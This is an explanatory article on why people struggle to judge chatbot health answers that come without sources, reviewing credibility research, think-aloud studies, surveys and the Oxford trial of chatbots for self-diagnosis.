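# Chatbots and the Ability to Judge Health Information: Missing Sources, Context and Means of Checking

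## What judging health information requires, and how lacking the means differs from over-reliance

AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot answer typed questions in conversational prose. They run on large language models, which produce text by predicting what is likely to come next, based on patterns in a very large body of writing. Many people now ask them health questions, such as what might explain a rash, what a blood test result means, or whether a pain needs a doctor. The answer is usually one fluent passage, often without the author, date, evidence or competing opinions that a reader would use to judge it. Much of the research on how people handle such answers concerns over-reliance, which means accepting a chatbot's answer when it is wrong. A separate worry is that even careful readers may have no way to tell a wrong answer from a right one.

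Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026) found in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* that 34% of US adults use chatbots for at least one of eight health purposes. A quarter use them to work out what is causing symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. Use falls from 44% of adults under 30 to 17% of those 65 and over. The survey reached 3,488 people in June 2026, with a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points. In the full results from the Pew Research Center (2026), 51% said they use chatbots at all. Of those who use chatbots for health, 47% called the information extremely or very helpful and another 48% somewhat helpful. These are users' own ratings, though, and someone who cannot check an answer may find a wrong one just as helpful as a right one.

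### One question, two kinds of answer

For example, someone who sleeps badly might ask a search engine whether melatonin would help. The results include a page from a public health service, a summary of a review of trials, a shop that sells the tablets and a forum where people disagree. Any of these could be wrong, but the reader has learned a fair amount before opening them, including that one has something to sell.

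The same person then asks a chatbot and gets three tidy paragraphs with a suggested dose, a caution about side effects and the phrase "studies suggest".

| Cue | Page of search results | Single chatbot reply without sources |
|---|---|---|
| Author or publisher | A name on each result, or one click away | Only the chatbot's own brand |
| Date | Often on the page | None for the claim |
| Rival views | Side by side | One blended answer |
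| Evidence | A study or guideline to open | "Studies suggest" |
| Commercial motive | The shop is plainly a shop | No sign of whether a seller's claim lies behind the wording |

Most of these cues concern provenance, or where a claim comes from, including its author, publisher, date and underlying evidence. Rival views belong to context, which is the information a reader needs to tell whether the claim applies. Context includes the reader's own circumstances, the strength of the evidence and whether experts disagree. "Studies suggest" is authority wording, which implies that a claim has support without identifying a source the reader can open.

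The comparison is a little unfair to chatbots, since many can now search the web and attach links, and a reply with good links is much closer to the left-hand column. But the order still differs. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, point out that web search gives people documents to compare, while a chatbot often gives its synthesised answer before it shows any source. They add that the same assistant may make a claim, name an authority for it and describe the supporting evidence. All three then come from one source, though they look independent.

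Many users like chatbots because they give a single tailored response. Ramesh, Daneshzand and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognitive Demands and Strategies While Using Off-The-Shelf AI Conversational Agents*, note that this spares people the effort of piecing together information from scattered places. It also means they don't have to choose between sources, which is when people do much of their judging.

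### How people judge what they read

Few people examine a health page closely. Metzger and Flanagin (2015), in *Psychological Approaches to Credibility Assessment Online*, describe six mental shortcuts that people use instead. They trust names they recognise (reputation), sources that other people vouch for (endorsement) and claims that appear in more than one independent source (consistency). They favour what they already believe (self-confirmation). They turn away from pages that break their expectations, for example with spelling mistakes (expectancy violation), and from pages that seem intended to get their money (persuasive intent). The list goes back to focus groups with 109 participants, described in *Social and Heuristic Approaches to Credibility Evaluation Online* (2010).

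Shortcuts are not necessarily foolish. Metzger and Flanagin cite growing evidence that they can do as well as more laborious methods. But a shortcut needs something to work on, and the melatonin reply offers very little. Reputation attaches to the company behind the chatbot, not to whoever first made the claim. Consistency needs a second source, and a user who types "are you sure?" goes back to the system that produced the answer. Bad spelling is no help, because a chatbot spells its wrong answers as well as its right ones. A seller's claim, once the chatbot has reworded it, no longer sits next to a price. The shortcut that survives untouched is self-confirmation, which is arguably the worst of the six. (This is an inference from a list that predates the chatbots, not an experimental result.)

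Fact checkers use a better and quicker method called lateral reading. They leave a page to see what independent sources say about the claim and its author. In *Lateral Reading*, Wineburg and McGrew (2017) watched 45 people assess live websites: 10 professional fact checkers, 10 historians with doctorates and 25 Stanford undergraduates. One task used two articles about school bullying. One was from the American Academy of Pediatrics, which has 64,000 members. The other was from the American College of Pediatricians, a group of perhaps 200 to 500 that broke away in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples. Both groups have medical names and official-looking websites.

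Wineburg and McGrew scored each person's conclusions about the breakaway group's site from 0 to 2. Every fact checker scored 2, while the historians averaged 0.7 and the students 0.16. Of the students, 60% thought the breakaway group was the more reliable of the two. The fact checkers left the opening page after 32 seconds on average (one took eight) to find out who the organisation was. Most of the historians stayed on the page and read carefully, and nine students never left the site. Seven of the ten historians took the references at the foot of the article as a sign of quality.

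The study is small, and its tasks concerned social and political questions more than medicine. Still, the students had the whole web available and most of them used it poorly, so a page of search results gives a reader only the opportunity to check. Metzger and Flanagin report much the same of internet users in general, who said they verified what they found only "rarely" to "occasionally". It would be a mistake to compare chatbot users with a public that checked everything, because there was no such public. But the fact checkers' method began with a name to look up. The melatonin reader has no author to investigate, though they can still search for the claim.

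Health material also has a formal checklist, DISCERN, which a team at Oxford developed in the 1990s for leaflets and other written information about treatments. It has 15 questions plus an overall rating, each scored from 1 to 5. The first eight questions concern whether a reader can trust the publication, and the rest concern what it covers, such as benefits, risks and what happens without treatment. In *The DISCERN Handbook*, Charnock (1998) explains that Question 4 is about whether the sources are clear, Question 5 about their dates, Question 6 about balance and Question 8 about whether the text mentions uncertainty. A leaflet that mentions no sources gets 1 on Question 4, so it cannot score high on dates, and Charnock tells raters not to mark it high on balance either.

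Charnock is also clear that DISCERN cannot establish whether information is true, since that would take checking against other sources. A good score on Question 4 means only that a reader is in a position to check. That limitation makes DISCERN useful for the present subject, because it separates the means of judging from the accuracy of what one judges. (Researchers now score chatbot answers with it too, as in *Large language models and child mortality*.)

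Health advice without sources predates chatbots. In the handbook, Charnock expected very few publications to rate highly on sources or dates, because in 1998 it was not yet common practice to give them. Charnock told raters not to count the author or producer as a source, because leaflets nearly always gave this information, so it could not separate good ones from bad. A chatbot reply without sources also lacks this information about who produced it.

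### Missing means and over-reliance

Over-reliance is clearest when people could check a chatbot's false answer but accept it without doing so. This happened in a study by Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, which gave 77 participants a chatbot with plausible false statements planted in it. The tasks were a quiz, an article summary and a travel plan, none of them about health. Participants had a search engine beside the chatbot, and for the summary they also had a text to check against. Those who relied on the chatbot most copied whole sections of its output. Some hesitated over a false statement and asked a follow-up question, but then accepted it.

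The melatonin reader has a different problem, which Fok and Weld (2023) illustrate with a maze in *In Search of Verifiability*. If a program reports only that the maze has a way out, a person can trust it blindly, disregard it, or solve the whole maze alone. If the program also highlights a route, the same person can trace it in a few seconds and catch a false one. Similarly, someone can read three unsourced paragraphs on melatonin as slowly and sceptically as they like and still be unable to tell a false paragraph from a true one, because they have no means of checking.

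Lacking the means to check information and relying too much on a chatbot therefore affect different people. Missing sources matter most to careful readers, who would have checked them, and little to people who never check anything. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) makes a related point about AI systems in general, that some failures both add errors and weaken whatever would have caught them. It is a perspective piece with no new data.

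A serious objection is that lacking the means to check may be just one cause of over-reliance and need no category of its own, since over-reliance by definition covers anyone who accepts a wrong answer, whether or not they could have checked it. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) provide the best support for this view in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They treat over-reliance as a choice, in which people weigh the effort of checking against what they would gain from being right. In five studies with 731 people, mostly using maze puzzles, participants accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation was easier to check, and fewer when a correct answer earned more money. On this account, a missing source only makes checking take much more effort, and the melatonin reader could still use a search engine.

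Lacking the means to judge health information is more than a cause of over-reliance, because someone who can't tell good answers from bad will also reject good ones, which is under-reliance. The line between being unable to check an answer and failing to check it isn't sharp, though. Fok and Weld describe the ability to verify as a spectrum, and a link that nobody clicks differs only in degree from a source that would take an hour to track down. Still, a fresh search can't recover everything a chatbot's answer leaves out. It may turn up a page that agrees with the chatbot, but not the evidence the answer rested on. And if the answer left out an exception for people taking a certain medicine, a reader who has never heard of the exception won't think to search for it.

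Lacking the means to check an answer also differs from over-reliance in how much blame the person deserves. Fok and Weld distinguish between judging reliance by its outcome and judging it by the strategy behind it. Trusting an unsourced answer from a usually accurate chatbot may turn out badly and still have been a sensible strategy, given what the person had to go on. It is harder to excuse someone who ignores a link to the relevant guideline before changing a dose.

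Researchers can test which remedy works by showing two groups the same mixture of right and wrong answers and giving one group a verification aid. This is anything in or beside the chatbot that helps a user check an answer, such as a link, a source card or a fact-check button. If the people with the aid get better at telling right answers from wrong ones, the lack of means was doing harm. If they ignore the aid and still accept everything, the problem is over-reliance. If they accept fewer answers, right and wrong alike, the aid has worked only as a warning. Experiments with such aids now exist. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) reports one on health misinformation.

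Incentives offer a second way to distinguish over-reliance from lacking the means to check. Higher pay reduced over-reliance in Vasconcelos and colleagues' experiment, where participants could check the AI's answer against the maze in front of them. When people have nothing to check against, a bigger reward should make them more anxious without improving their accuracy.

Some evidence comes from outside health. Fok and Weld reviewed 29 results from earlier experiments in which an AI system advised a person and explained its advice. In five, the person and system together clearly did better than either alone, and in all five the explanation let the person verify the answer. In three more, the pair also did better, but they did so without the explanation too. The other 21 showed no such gain, and in none of them did the explanation allow verification. This evidence is weaker than an experiment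 that varied verifiability on purpose, because Fok and Weld sorted the results themselves after the studies were finished. Similarly, in interviews for *Comparing LLM-Based Conversational and Graphical Interfaces for Industrial Decision Tasks* (2026), participants who had worked with both a chatbot and a dashboard said that how far they relied on an answer depended on whether they could inspect its basis.

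### Why relying less is not the same as judging better

Any such test should measure discernment, which is the share of correct answers a person accepts minus the share of incorrect answers they accept. Counting only the incorrect answers people accept is not enough, because a person can lower that number by distrusting everything.

Suppose a chatbot gives 100 health answers, 80 right and 20 wrong. User A trusts it and accepts 95% of both kinds. User B has read alarming news stories and accepts 60% of both kinds. User C has some way of checking and accepts 90% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. A correct call is accepting a right answer or rejecting a wrong one.

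| User | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | Correct calls (of 100) | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, trusting | 76 | 19 | 77 | 0 points |
| B, wary | 48 | 12 | 56 | 0 points |
| C, able to check | 72 | 8 | 84 | 50 points |

A study that measured only over-reliance would count B as a success, because B accepted 12 wrong answers and A accepted 19. But B also rejected 32 right answers, while A rejected only 4. B relies less than A but judges no better, because each is as likely to accept a wrong answer as a right one.

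Experiments have found people like B. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe earlier work on cognitive forcing, which makes people stop and think, for instance by having them wait before they see the AI's explanation. It made people less likely to accept the AI's advice, whether it was wrong or right.

Better discernment does not always produce more correct calls. If the chatbot is right a fraction p of the time, and a user accepts a share a of its right answers and w of its wrong ones, the user's share of correct calls is p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − w). This is 0.05 + 0.9p for A and 0.6 + 0.3p for C, and the two are equal when p is about 0.92. With a chatbot that is right 95% of the time, A makes 90.5 correct calls per hundred and C makes 88.5, because most of the answers C rejects are now right.

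The means of checking can still matter when chatbots are highly accurate, because some mistakes about health often do more harm than others. Wrongly dismissing a sound tip about sleep does little harm, while accepting a wrong dose could do a lot. At 95% accuracy, A accepts 4.75 wrong answers per hundred and C accepts 2. If accepting a wrong answer does twice the harm of rejecting a right one, C again does better than A. A good study therefore reports both kinds of error, so that readers can weigh them by the harm each could do.

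### Three meanings of "erode"

People who say that chatbots erode critical thinking may mean any of three things, and each needs its own evidence.

They may mean that someone judges a particular answer less accurately than they would have judged the same claim on a page with an author and a date. This can happen in a minute, without any change in the person. One of Wineburg and McGrew's fact checkers, given the melatonin reply, would have no organisation to look up. A study of this effect should measure how well people tell true claims from false ones when they read the answers.

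They may mean that people get less practice. If one answer replaces four search results, people have fewer chances to notice a publisher or compare two views. Records of what people open and compare could show this. But internet users said they seldom verified anything, so many of them may have had little practice already.

Over-reliance may also mean skill loss, a lasting decline in how well a person judges information without help. Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026) warn of this in *AI as Part of Self* and think the abilities at risk include critical evaluation and keeping track of where a claim came from. They acknowledge the counterargument that people have long handed memory and calculation over to writing and machines, and that mental work usually reorganised around the new tool. They think generative AI is different because it takes over the weighing of evidence, which earlier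 tools left to people. That is plausible, but theirs is a position paper and did not measure anyone's skill. To show skill loss, researchers would have to follow people for weeks or longer, take the chatbot away, and compare their judgment with that of similar people who had not used one.

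## How people judge chatbot health answers that come without sources

People who get a health answer without a source still have to decide whether to believe it. Ramesh and colleagues watched 15 people do this, and asked them to say what they were thinking as they typed and read. With an internal medicine physician, the team wrote six scenarios about allergies, insomnia, digestive trouble, migraines, diabetes and high blood pressure. Each participant got two at random, imagined having the problem and used a chatbot to find out about it. (Six scenarios make 15 possible pairs, so 15 people were enough to cover every pair once.)

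The participants were between 21 and 78 years old, and four had never used a chatbot before. For the study, they all used the same one, which the team built to look like ChatGPT. It ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that newer models have since surpassed, and its replies rarely included sources.

### The work of monitoring one's own thinking

Metacognition is awareness and control of one's own thinking, such as noticing that you haven't understood a paragraph and rereading it. A task makes metacognitive demands when doing it well requires a lot of this. The term comes from *The Metacognitive Demands and Opportunities of Generative AI* (2023), in which Tankelevitch and colleagues applied it to generative AI in general. Ramesh and colleagues looked for the same demands in health questions.

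A doctor asks when a pain began, how often it comes and how bad it is, and notices if the patient is vague. Someone typing to a chatbot has to think of those questions alone, and judge whether they have said enough and whether the reply took all of it into account.

People may not know how hard they find it to judge chatbot health answers that come without sources. Participants averaged 16 out of 19 on a questionnaire about how well they monitor their own thinking, but once they started typing, they described difficulties that their scores did not reflect. Surveys that ask people how carefully they judge health information may also miss such difficulties.

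The first difficulty was forming a question. Nine of the 15 people had trouble with how to begin or what to include, and 11 struggled to put bodily sensations into words. Four withheld personal details and asked only broad questions, such as what commonly causes stomach pain. This protected their privacy, but a general reply about stomach pain can't account for someone's age or medicines.

Five others first tested the chatbot with a question they could already answer, such as what migraines are, and shared more only if the reply matched what they knew. This is sensible when there is no source to look at, but it tests the chatbot on easy material. A chatbot can describe migraines correctly and still be wrong about whether a particular headache needs urgent care.

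Six people remembered and added a symptom halfway through the conversation. Most found that the advice hardly changed, and four started again so that the advice would take the symptom into account.

### What people did with the reply

The replies were hard to judge partly because they looked thorough. Eight people didn't know how to weigh the points in a long block of text. One worried about reading the first cause on a list and becoming convinced it was the right one. All four newcomers were uneasy about not knowing where the information came from, and one said of the chatbot, "It sounds so sure, but I don't know if it's right".

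The participants found various ways to cope.

| What people did | People (of 15) | What it could tell them |
|---|---|---|
| Checked whether the opening lines restated their question | 6 | Whether the reply was about their problem |
| Compared the reply with a familiar site, such as Mayo Clinic or WebMD | 5 | Whether another publisher agreed |
| Read mainly the bold headings or highlighted phrases | 5 | Which points the reply stressed |
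| Skipped to the closing summary | 4 | The gist |
| Scanned for words such as "doctor" or "blood test" | 3 | Whether the reply pointed towards medical care |
| Rewrote the reply as their own notes | 3 | What they had learned and what was missing |
| Asked the chatbot for references | 3 | Where to look next |

Only comparing sites and asking for references could bring in evidence from outside the chatbot's reply. Between five and eight of the 15 participants tried at least one of these, since the same person may have done both. Participants also said they relied on their own judgment about whether to trust the content when nothing showed where it came from. Ramesh and colleagues do not report how many said this.

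The other habits helped people get through a long answer but did little to help them judge whether it was true. Scanning for "doctor", for example, can lead people to read a reply cautiously. One participant saw "blood tests" and decided that it was probably time to book an appointment. But if a chatbot wrongly left out the advice to see a doctor, the same habit would reassure someone who needed care.

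People's confidence in an answer sometimes changed for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. It rose when a reply began by repeating the details they had given. Six people also became more confident when the chatbot shortened or reordered its answer as instructed, which they took as a sign that they had found the right way to ask. Four older participants lost confidence when they saw medical terms they didn't know, because they assumed the chatbot had misunderstood them. Some of those terms may have been correct, so these participants may have been doubting a good answer.

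Asking the chatbot for references often didn't help either. Some of the references were research papers, and one participant who couldn't follow them remained unconvinced. References are only useful to people who can understand them, and a plainly written page from a health service might have helped this participant more than a better study.

### Deciding what to do

The participants were more careful about acting on answers than about reading them. Seven treated the causes the chatbot suggested as ideas to look into. Four had a rule to stop using the chatbot once it mentioned medicines or tests, and six said they had to make decisions themselves.

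Rules like these work even for someone who can't tell a right answer from a wrong one, because they limit the harm a wrong answer can do. In Fok and Weld's terms, they are a reasonable strategy given the information people had. But someone who ignores all chatbot answers about medicines will also ignore the correct warnings in them.

Participants had more trouble keeping control of the conversation. Eight people relied on the chatbot's suggested follow-up questions, and some ended up on topics they hadn't meant to explore. One had planned to ask about treatment but answered questions about lifestyle instead.

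A study of 15 people can show that these habits exist, but not how common they are. This sample was not random, and even if it had been, a habit found in five of the 15 could plausibly be shared by anywhere from about 15% to 58% of the public. Most participants were also fairly confident about finding health information, with 13 rating their confidence between 5 and 9 out of 10. They were talking to a researcher throughout, which probably made them more reflective than they would be alone with a worrying symptom.

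### Accuracy with and without search results

Ramesh and colleagues didn't mark the replies as right or wrong, so their study can't show whether any of these habits improve people's judgment. Testing this requires questions with known answers, as in the Oxford trial of chatbots for self-diagnosis.

In *Exploring User Behavior and Validation Proficiency in Assessing Responses*, Huang and Hong asked 15 people aged 22 to 27 to judge 30 true-or-false answers about Alzheimer's disease from GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. Twenty-eight answers were right and two were deliberately wrong. Participants could choose "correct", "incorrect" or "I'm not sure". They first saw each answer alone, then in a second round beside ten Google results that they could open.

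| Average per person | Answer alone | Answer with search results |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 28) | 19.6 (70%) | 21.7 (77%) |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 2) | 1.0 (50%) | 1.5 (73%) |
| Discernment | 20 points | 4 points |
| Time per answer | 39 seconds | 82 seconds |

Discernment can be calculated from Huang and Hong's averages, though they don't report it. The rise in right answers accepted was statistically significant (p = 0.034), and the rise in wrong answers accepted narrowly missed significance (p = 0.052). They also calculated an F1 score, which combines the share of right answers that people accepted with the share of accepted answers that were right. It rose from 0.80 to 0.84, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

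The search results made people more willing to believe the chatbot. Because it was nearly always right, they judged more of its answers correctly, even though by these figures they got worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

The apparent fall in discernment shouldn't carry much weight, however, because it rests on seven extra mistakes among 15 people who each judged two wrong answers. People also saw every answer twice in the same order, so some of the change may come from the second look. The way people used the results may have mattered too. Those who dug further into the links tended to be right more often about the answers they accepted (a correlation of 0.53), while those who only skimmed were more likely to accept a wrong one. The experiments on fact-checking access are a better test of whether such help works.

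When answers came without sources, participants failed to accept over eight of the 28 right ones. Too much doubt was also a problem, although much of the worry about chatbots is about people believing too much.

### Patients and caregivers who ask where answers come from

Nobody in either study was researching an illness of their own. Wardle, Urbani and Wang (2025) came closer to ordinary use in *Evolving Health Information–Seeking Behavior in the Context of Google AI Overviews*. In 2024 they asked 27 people to think aloud while researching two questions on Google, ChatGPT and Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant. One question was whether the herb St John's wort treats depression. Participants chose the other, on topics that included a partner's breast cancer, a jellyfish sting and whether to take statins.

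Two-thirds of participants said they were concerned that ChatGPT didn't cite its sources. About half said they were more willing to trust an AI tool when it agreed with something they had already seen or heard. This is the consistency shortcut that Metzger and Flanagin describe, and it can work well. But participants could make this comparison partly because the researchers had them search Google before using ChatGPT. Someone who goes to the chatbot first may have only a vague memory to compare its answer with.

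Cancer survivors raised the same concern in interviews for *Evaluation of Cancer Survivors' Experience of Using AI-Based Conversational Tools* (Khairat, Mehraby and colleagues, 2025). All 21 would rather take medical advice about their cancer from a health professional than from a chatbot. Some worried that a chatbot couldn't tell misinformation from information, and one had seen AI invent authors and journals. Participants said links would let them investigate further and feel more confident. They also said they would be less likely to follow up with their doctors if a chatbot gave evidence-based sources.

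That may be fine if they read and understand the sources. But if a link reassures them merely because it is there, it could do harm by replacing a conversation with someone who knows the patient's history. Some of the survivors pointed out that people differ in how well they can judge a source. The study didn't require any experience with chatbots, so many of their remarks were about what they thought they would do.

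Caregivers also want sources, but in one study they complained more often about long-winded answers. Huang, Cecil and colleagues (2026), in *Factors Shaping Trust and Satisfaction With AI Medical Chatbots*, asked 191 caregivers of children to rate GPT-4o's answers about common childhood infections. Before seeing any answers, over 80% gave credibility high or very high importance. Of the 415 negative comments they later wrote, 49 were about missing or doubtful sources, while 120 were about answers that were too long or slow to get to the point. Credible sources came up in 47 of 443 positive comments.

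Their ratings showed a similar pattern. Each one-point rise in a caregiver's rating of an answer's usefulness was associated with 2.5 times the odds of a higher satisfaction rating, compared with 1.5 times for credibility. These are only associations, and a satisfied caregiver may still have the wrong answer. But they suggest people can sincerely say sources matter and still be happy with a short, practical reply that has none. As a compromise, one caregiver suggested that answers name a reputable place to read more, such as WebMD or the US public health agencies.

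### Why little checking need not mean much trust

The largest of these studies of what people did with chatbot answers is *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models* (Yun and Bickmore, 2025), a survey from May 2024. Yun and Bickmore recruited 300 people in several countries through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and analysed the answers of the 297 who passed an attention check. They asked which online sources people had used for health information in the past year, and whether they had cross-checked or followed what they found. Only 63 had used chatbots for health information.

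| Source | Users | Cross-checked it | Followed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search engines | 291 | 49.5% | 63.2% |
| Health websites | 203 | 31.0% | 65.0% |
| Social media | 119 | 36.4% | 50.0% |
| Health forums | 84 | 22.6% | 58.3% |
| Chatbots | 63 | 19.4% | 48.4% |
| Health apps | 54 | 11.3% | 58.5% |
| Voice assistants | 24 | 12.5% | 41.7% |

Chatbot users checked and followed advice less than users of search engines, health websites, social media and forums. Users of health apps and voice assistants checked even less. The 19.4% doesn't look like a sign of blind trust, because then more chatbot users should have followed what they read. Someone may leave a chatbot's advice on heartburn unchecked because they find it dubious and ignore it.

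The percentages imply that 62 of the 63 people answered, of whom 12 cross-checked the advice and 30 followed it. At least 20 people therefore did neither, and at least 18 trusted the advice enough to follow it without checking. The exact numbers can't be worked out because Yun and Bickmore don't report how many people did both.

Differences in trust don't explain why people checked information from some sources more than others. The median trustworthiness rating was 4 out of 5 for every source in the table, but the share of people who checked ranged from 11% to almost 50%. Convenience may explain some of the difference, because a page of search results links directly to other sources. People also asked about different topics. Only 27% of chatbot users had asked a chatbot about medicines, while 51% of search engine users had searched for them, and people may see less need to check an answer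 about diet or exercise.

There is slight evidence that trust reduces checking. People with a more favourable attitude to AI cross-checked a little less across all their sources, with a correlation of −0.13.

The subgroup is too small to compare small differences reliably. For 12 people out of 62, the 95% confidence interval is about 11% to 31%, and for 30 out of 62 it is about 36% to 61%. The difference in checking between chatbots and search engines is large enough to remain clear despite this uncertainty, but the difference between chatbots and forums is not. The participants were also paid to do online tasks, so they were probably more comfortable with technology than most people.

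Wardle and colleagues also found that people use chatbots without trusting them. Of their 27 participants, 15 used information from AI tools that they doubted, provided that it helped them search further. For instance, ChatGPT gave them keywords to put into Google.

### How little research has looked at checking

*Consumer and Patient Health Information Seeking With Generative AI Tools* (Alon and Levkovich, September 2026) is a scoping review, which maps the research on a topic without combining the results into one estimate. It includes 27 studies, selected from 3,004 records. Concerns about credibility and trust were the most common barrier, appearing in 13 of the studies, and arose particularly when citations or other signs of accuracy were missing or hard to interpret.

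Only five of the 27 studies in the review reported features that helped people verify an answer, such as visible sources, transcripts, and ways to save an answer or return to it. The study by Wardle and colleagues is one of the five, so the review is not independent support for it. Many of the other 22 studies were surveys about people's willingness to use AI, and the researchers had no reason to ask about such features. The low count therefore doesn't show that the features are useless.

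A bigger problem is that most of the studies, 19 of 27, looked at people's intention to use AI for health information, while only six looked at whether people verified that information. Only two were experiments. None of the studies of verification concerned cancer or the management of chronic disease, where a mistake could be especially serious.

Alon and Levkovich also found that people tended to check more when they thought more was at stake. This limits studies that use imagined illnesses, because someone imagining a migraine has nothing at stake. Such studies can't show whether real patients would check more carefully because their health is at stake, or less because they are frightened, tired or in a hurry.

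Only one of the 27 studies, a survey of 2,406 people in the United States, recorded what people did after using a chatbot. Of those surveyed, 21.5% had used ChatGPT for health information. According to a description of the survey by Wardle and colleagues, 31% of those users said they had changed their medication because of what they read.

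## The Oxford trial of chatbots for self-diagnosis

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, February 2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues tested whether people reach the right conclusion about a health problem after talking to a chatbot. Their trial involved 1,298 UK adults and used ten health problems with known answers. The chatbots almost always named a relevant condition on their own. People who used them named one about a third of the time, less often than people who looked things up in their usual way.

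Three doctors wrote the scenarios, each about someone at home with symptoms, and revised them until they agreed on what the person should do. The underlying conditions included a common cold, pneumonia, gallstones and bleeding around the brain. Each scenario also contained irrelevant details, so participants had to work out which details mattered. Four other doctors then read the scenarios without knowing the intended answers and listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. The team merged these lists into one answer key per scenario.

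Participants joined through Prolific between August and October 2024 and received £2.25 each. The team assigned them at random to four groups, each with roughly the same make-up as the UK population. Three groups used a chatbot, one running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, one on Meta's Llama 3 and one on Cohere's Command R+, which searches the web before it answers. Participants couldn't tell which model they had. The fourth group, the control, used whatever they would normally use at home. Most of them used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually that of the National Health Service (NHS).

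Each person worked through up to two scenarios, and every group produced 600 responses. In each response, participants first chose one of five levels of care: looking after themselves at home, a routine appointment with a family doctor, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. Only the option the three doctors had agreed on counted as correct. Participants also named all the medical conditions they considered relevant to that choice, and this part counted as correct if at least one was in the answer key. Naming wrong conditions as well carried no penalty, but people named only 1.33 conditions on average, so few can have scored by listing many conditions.

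The team registered its design and analysis in advance, apart from the tests of the chatbots alone, which it added later.

### Scores with and without people

For the tests without people, Bean and colleagues gave each model the full text of a scenario and the same two questions.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
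| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| Average of the three alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a chatbot | Under 34.5% in each group | Under 44.2% in each group |
| Control group | Under half | About 43% |

People using the chatbots scored at least 60 percentage points lower than the chatbots alone at identifying conditions, and at least 12 points lower at choosing a level of care. The chatbots alone weren't very good at choosing a level of care either, and Llama 3 was not significantly better at it than the people who used it.

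The control group did significantly better than each of the three chatbot groups at naming a relevant condition (p < 0.001 for each). Its odds of naming one were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users (95% CI 1.45 to 2.13). Since chatbot users named one in fewer than 34.5% of responses, the control group did so in no more than about 48%. The control group was also better at naming the serious conditions that a doctor would want to rule out, with a ratio of 1.57.

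None of the chatbot groups differed significantly from the control group in identifying the right level of care (p-values from 0.56 to 0.86). The four groups together were right 43.0% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. People in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was.

Summaries of the trial often blur these two results. The paper's abstract describes chatbot users as no better than the control group on either measure, which is true but omits that they were worse at identifying conditions. In a summary for general readers, Bean and colleagues write that "people are better off not using chatbots", which the level-of-care results don't support. Nature Asia's press release *LLMs may not improve public medical decision-making* (2026) says that each participant received ten scenarios, but each received two.

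The statistical tests treat all 600 responses in a group as independent, although most came in pairs from the same person. This makes the results look a little more certain than they are. But the difference between groups in identifying conditions is large enough to remain statistically significant even if each pair counted as a single response.

### Where the right answer went missing

Participants could fail to give the right answer because the chatbot never mentioned it or because they saw it and left it out. Bean and colleagues searched the conversations to find out how often each happened.

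In conversation, GPT-4o mentioned a relevant condition 65.7% of the time, Llama 3 67.0% and Command R+ 73.2%. The average is about 69%, down from 95% when the models read the scenarios directly. But fewer than 34.5% of participants' final responses included a relevant condition. So in at least 34 of every 100 conversations, the model mentioned a relevant condition and the participant left it out of the final response. That is about half of the conversations in which a model mentioned one, and a larger loss than the earlier 26-point drop.

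To understand the first loss, the team read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information. Seven of these participants mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the chatbot asked. In a conversation about gallstones, one participant never said where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came, details that might have pointed to the answer.

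The models had not faced this difficulty with the scenario texts. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) describes a "preformulation gap" in medical tests of AI, which start from a case that someone has already put into clear words. Patients have to find those words themselves, which most of Ramesh and colleagues' participants struggled to do.

The chatbots also made mistakes. In two conversations, they gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones after the user supplied more details. In two others, they wrote mostly about a single term that was not central to the case, such as "Saudi Arabia". In one conversation, a chatbot recommended both a partial US phone number and the Australian emergency line, though the participants lived in the UK.

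The second loss concerns judgment more directly. The chatbots mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34.0% were in the doctors' answer key. Of the conditions that participants then listed, 38.7% were in it. Someone who picked at random from the chatbot's suggestions would have been right about 34% of the time, so participants chose only slightly better than chance. (This is not quite the same as discernment, because nobody had to accept or reject each suggestion, and some people will have listed conditions they thought of themselves.)

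Participants tended to be more confident about their chosen level of care when it was correct. But some relied on poor cues to judge the chatbot. When asked to justify their decisions, two treated it as though it were human, and one of them noted that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Another participant held back a symptom and later used it to test the chatbot's suggestions. Some of Ramesh and colleagues' participants similarly opened with a question they could already answer. Holding back a symptom is a better test because it concerns the actual problem, but it also gives the chatbot less information.

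### One headache and two answers

In one scenario, a 20-year-old engineering student is at the cinema with friends on a Friday night when he suddenly gets a very severe headache. He has no long-term illnesses. The cause is a subarachnoid haemorrhage, or bleeding around the brain, and he needs emergency care.

Two participants described this headache to GPT-4o. Both mentioned terrible pain, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one said the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o told that person to get emergency help and the other to lie down in a dark room.

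Although the second participant left out a vital detail, StatsChat (2026), a New Zealand statistics blog, points out that a stiff neck is also a sign of something very serious in this scenario. GPT-4o therefore had reason to ask how the headache began, or at least to warn that some headaches like this are emergencies.

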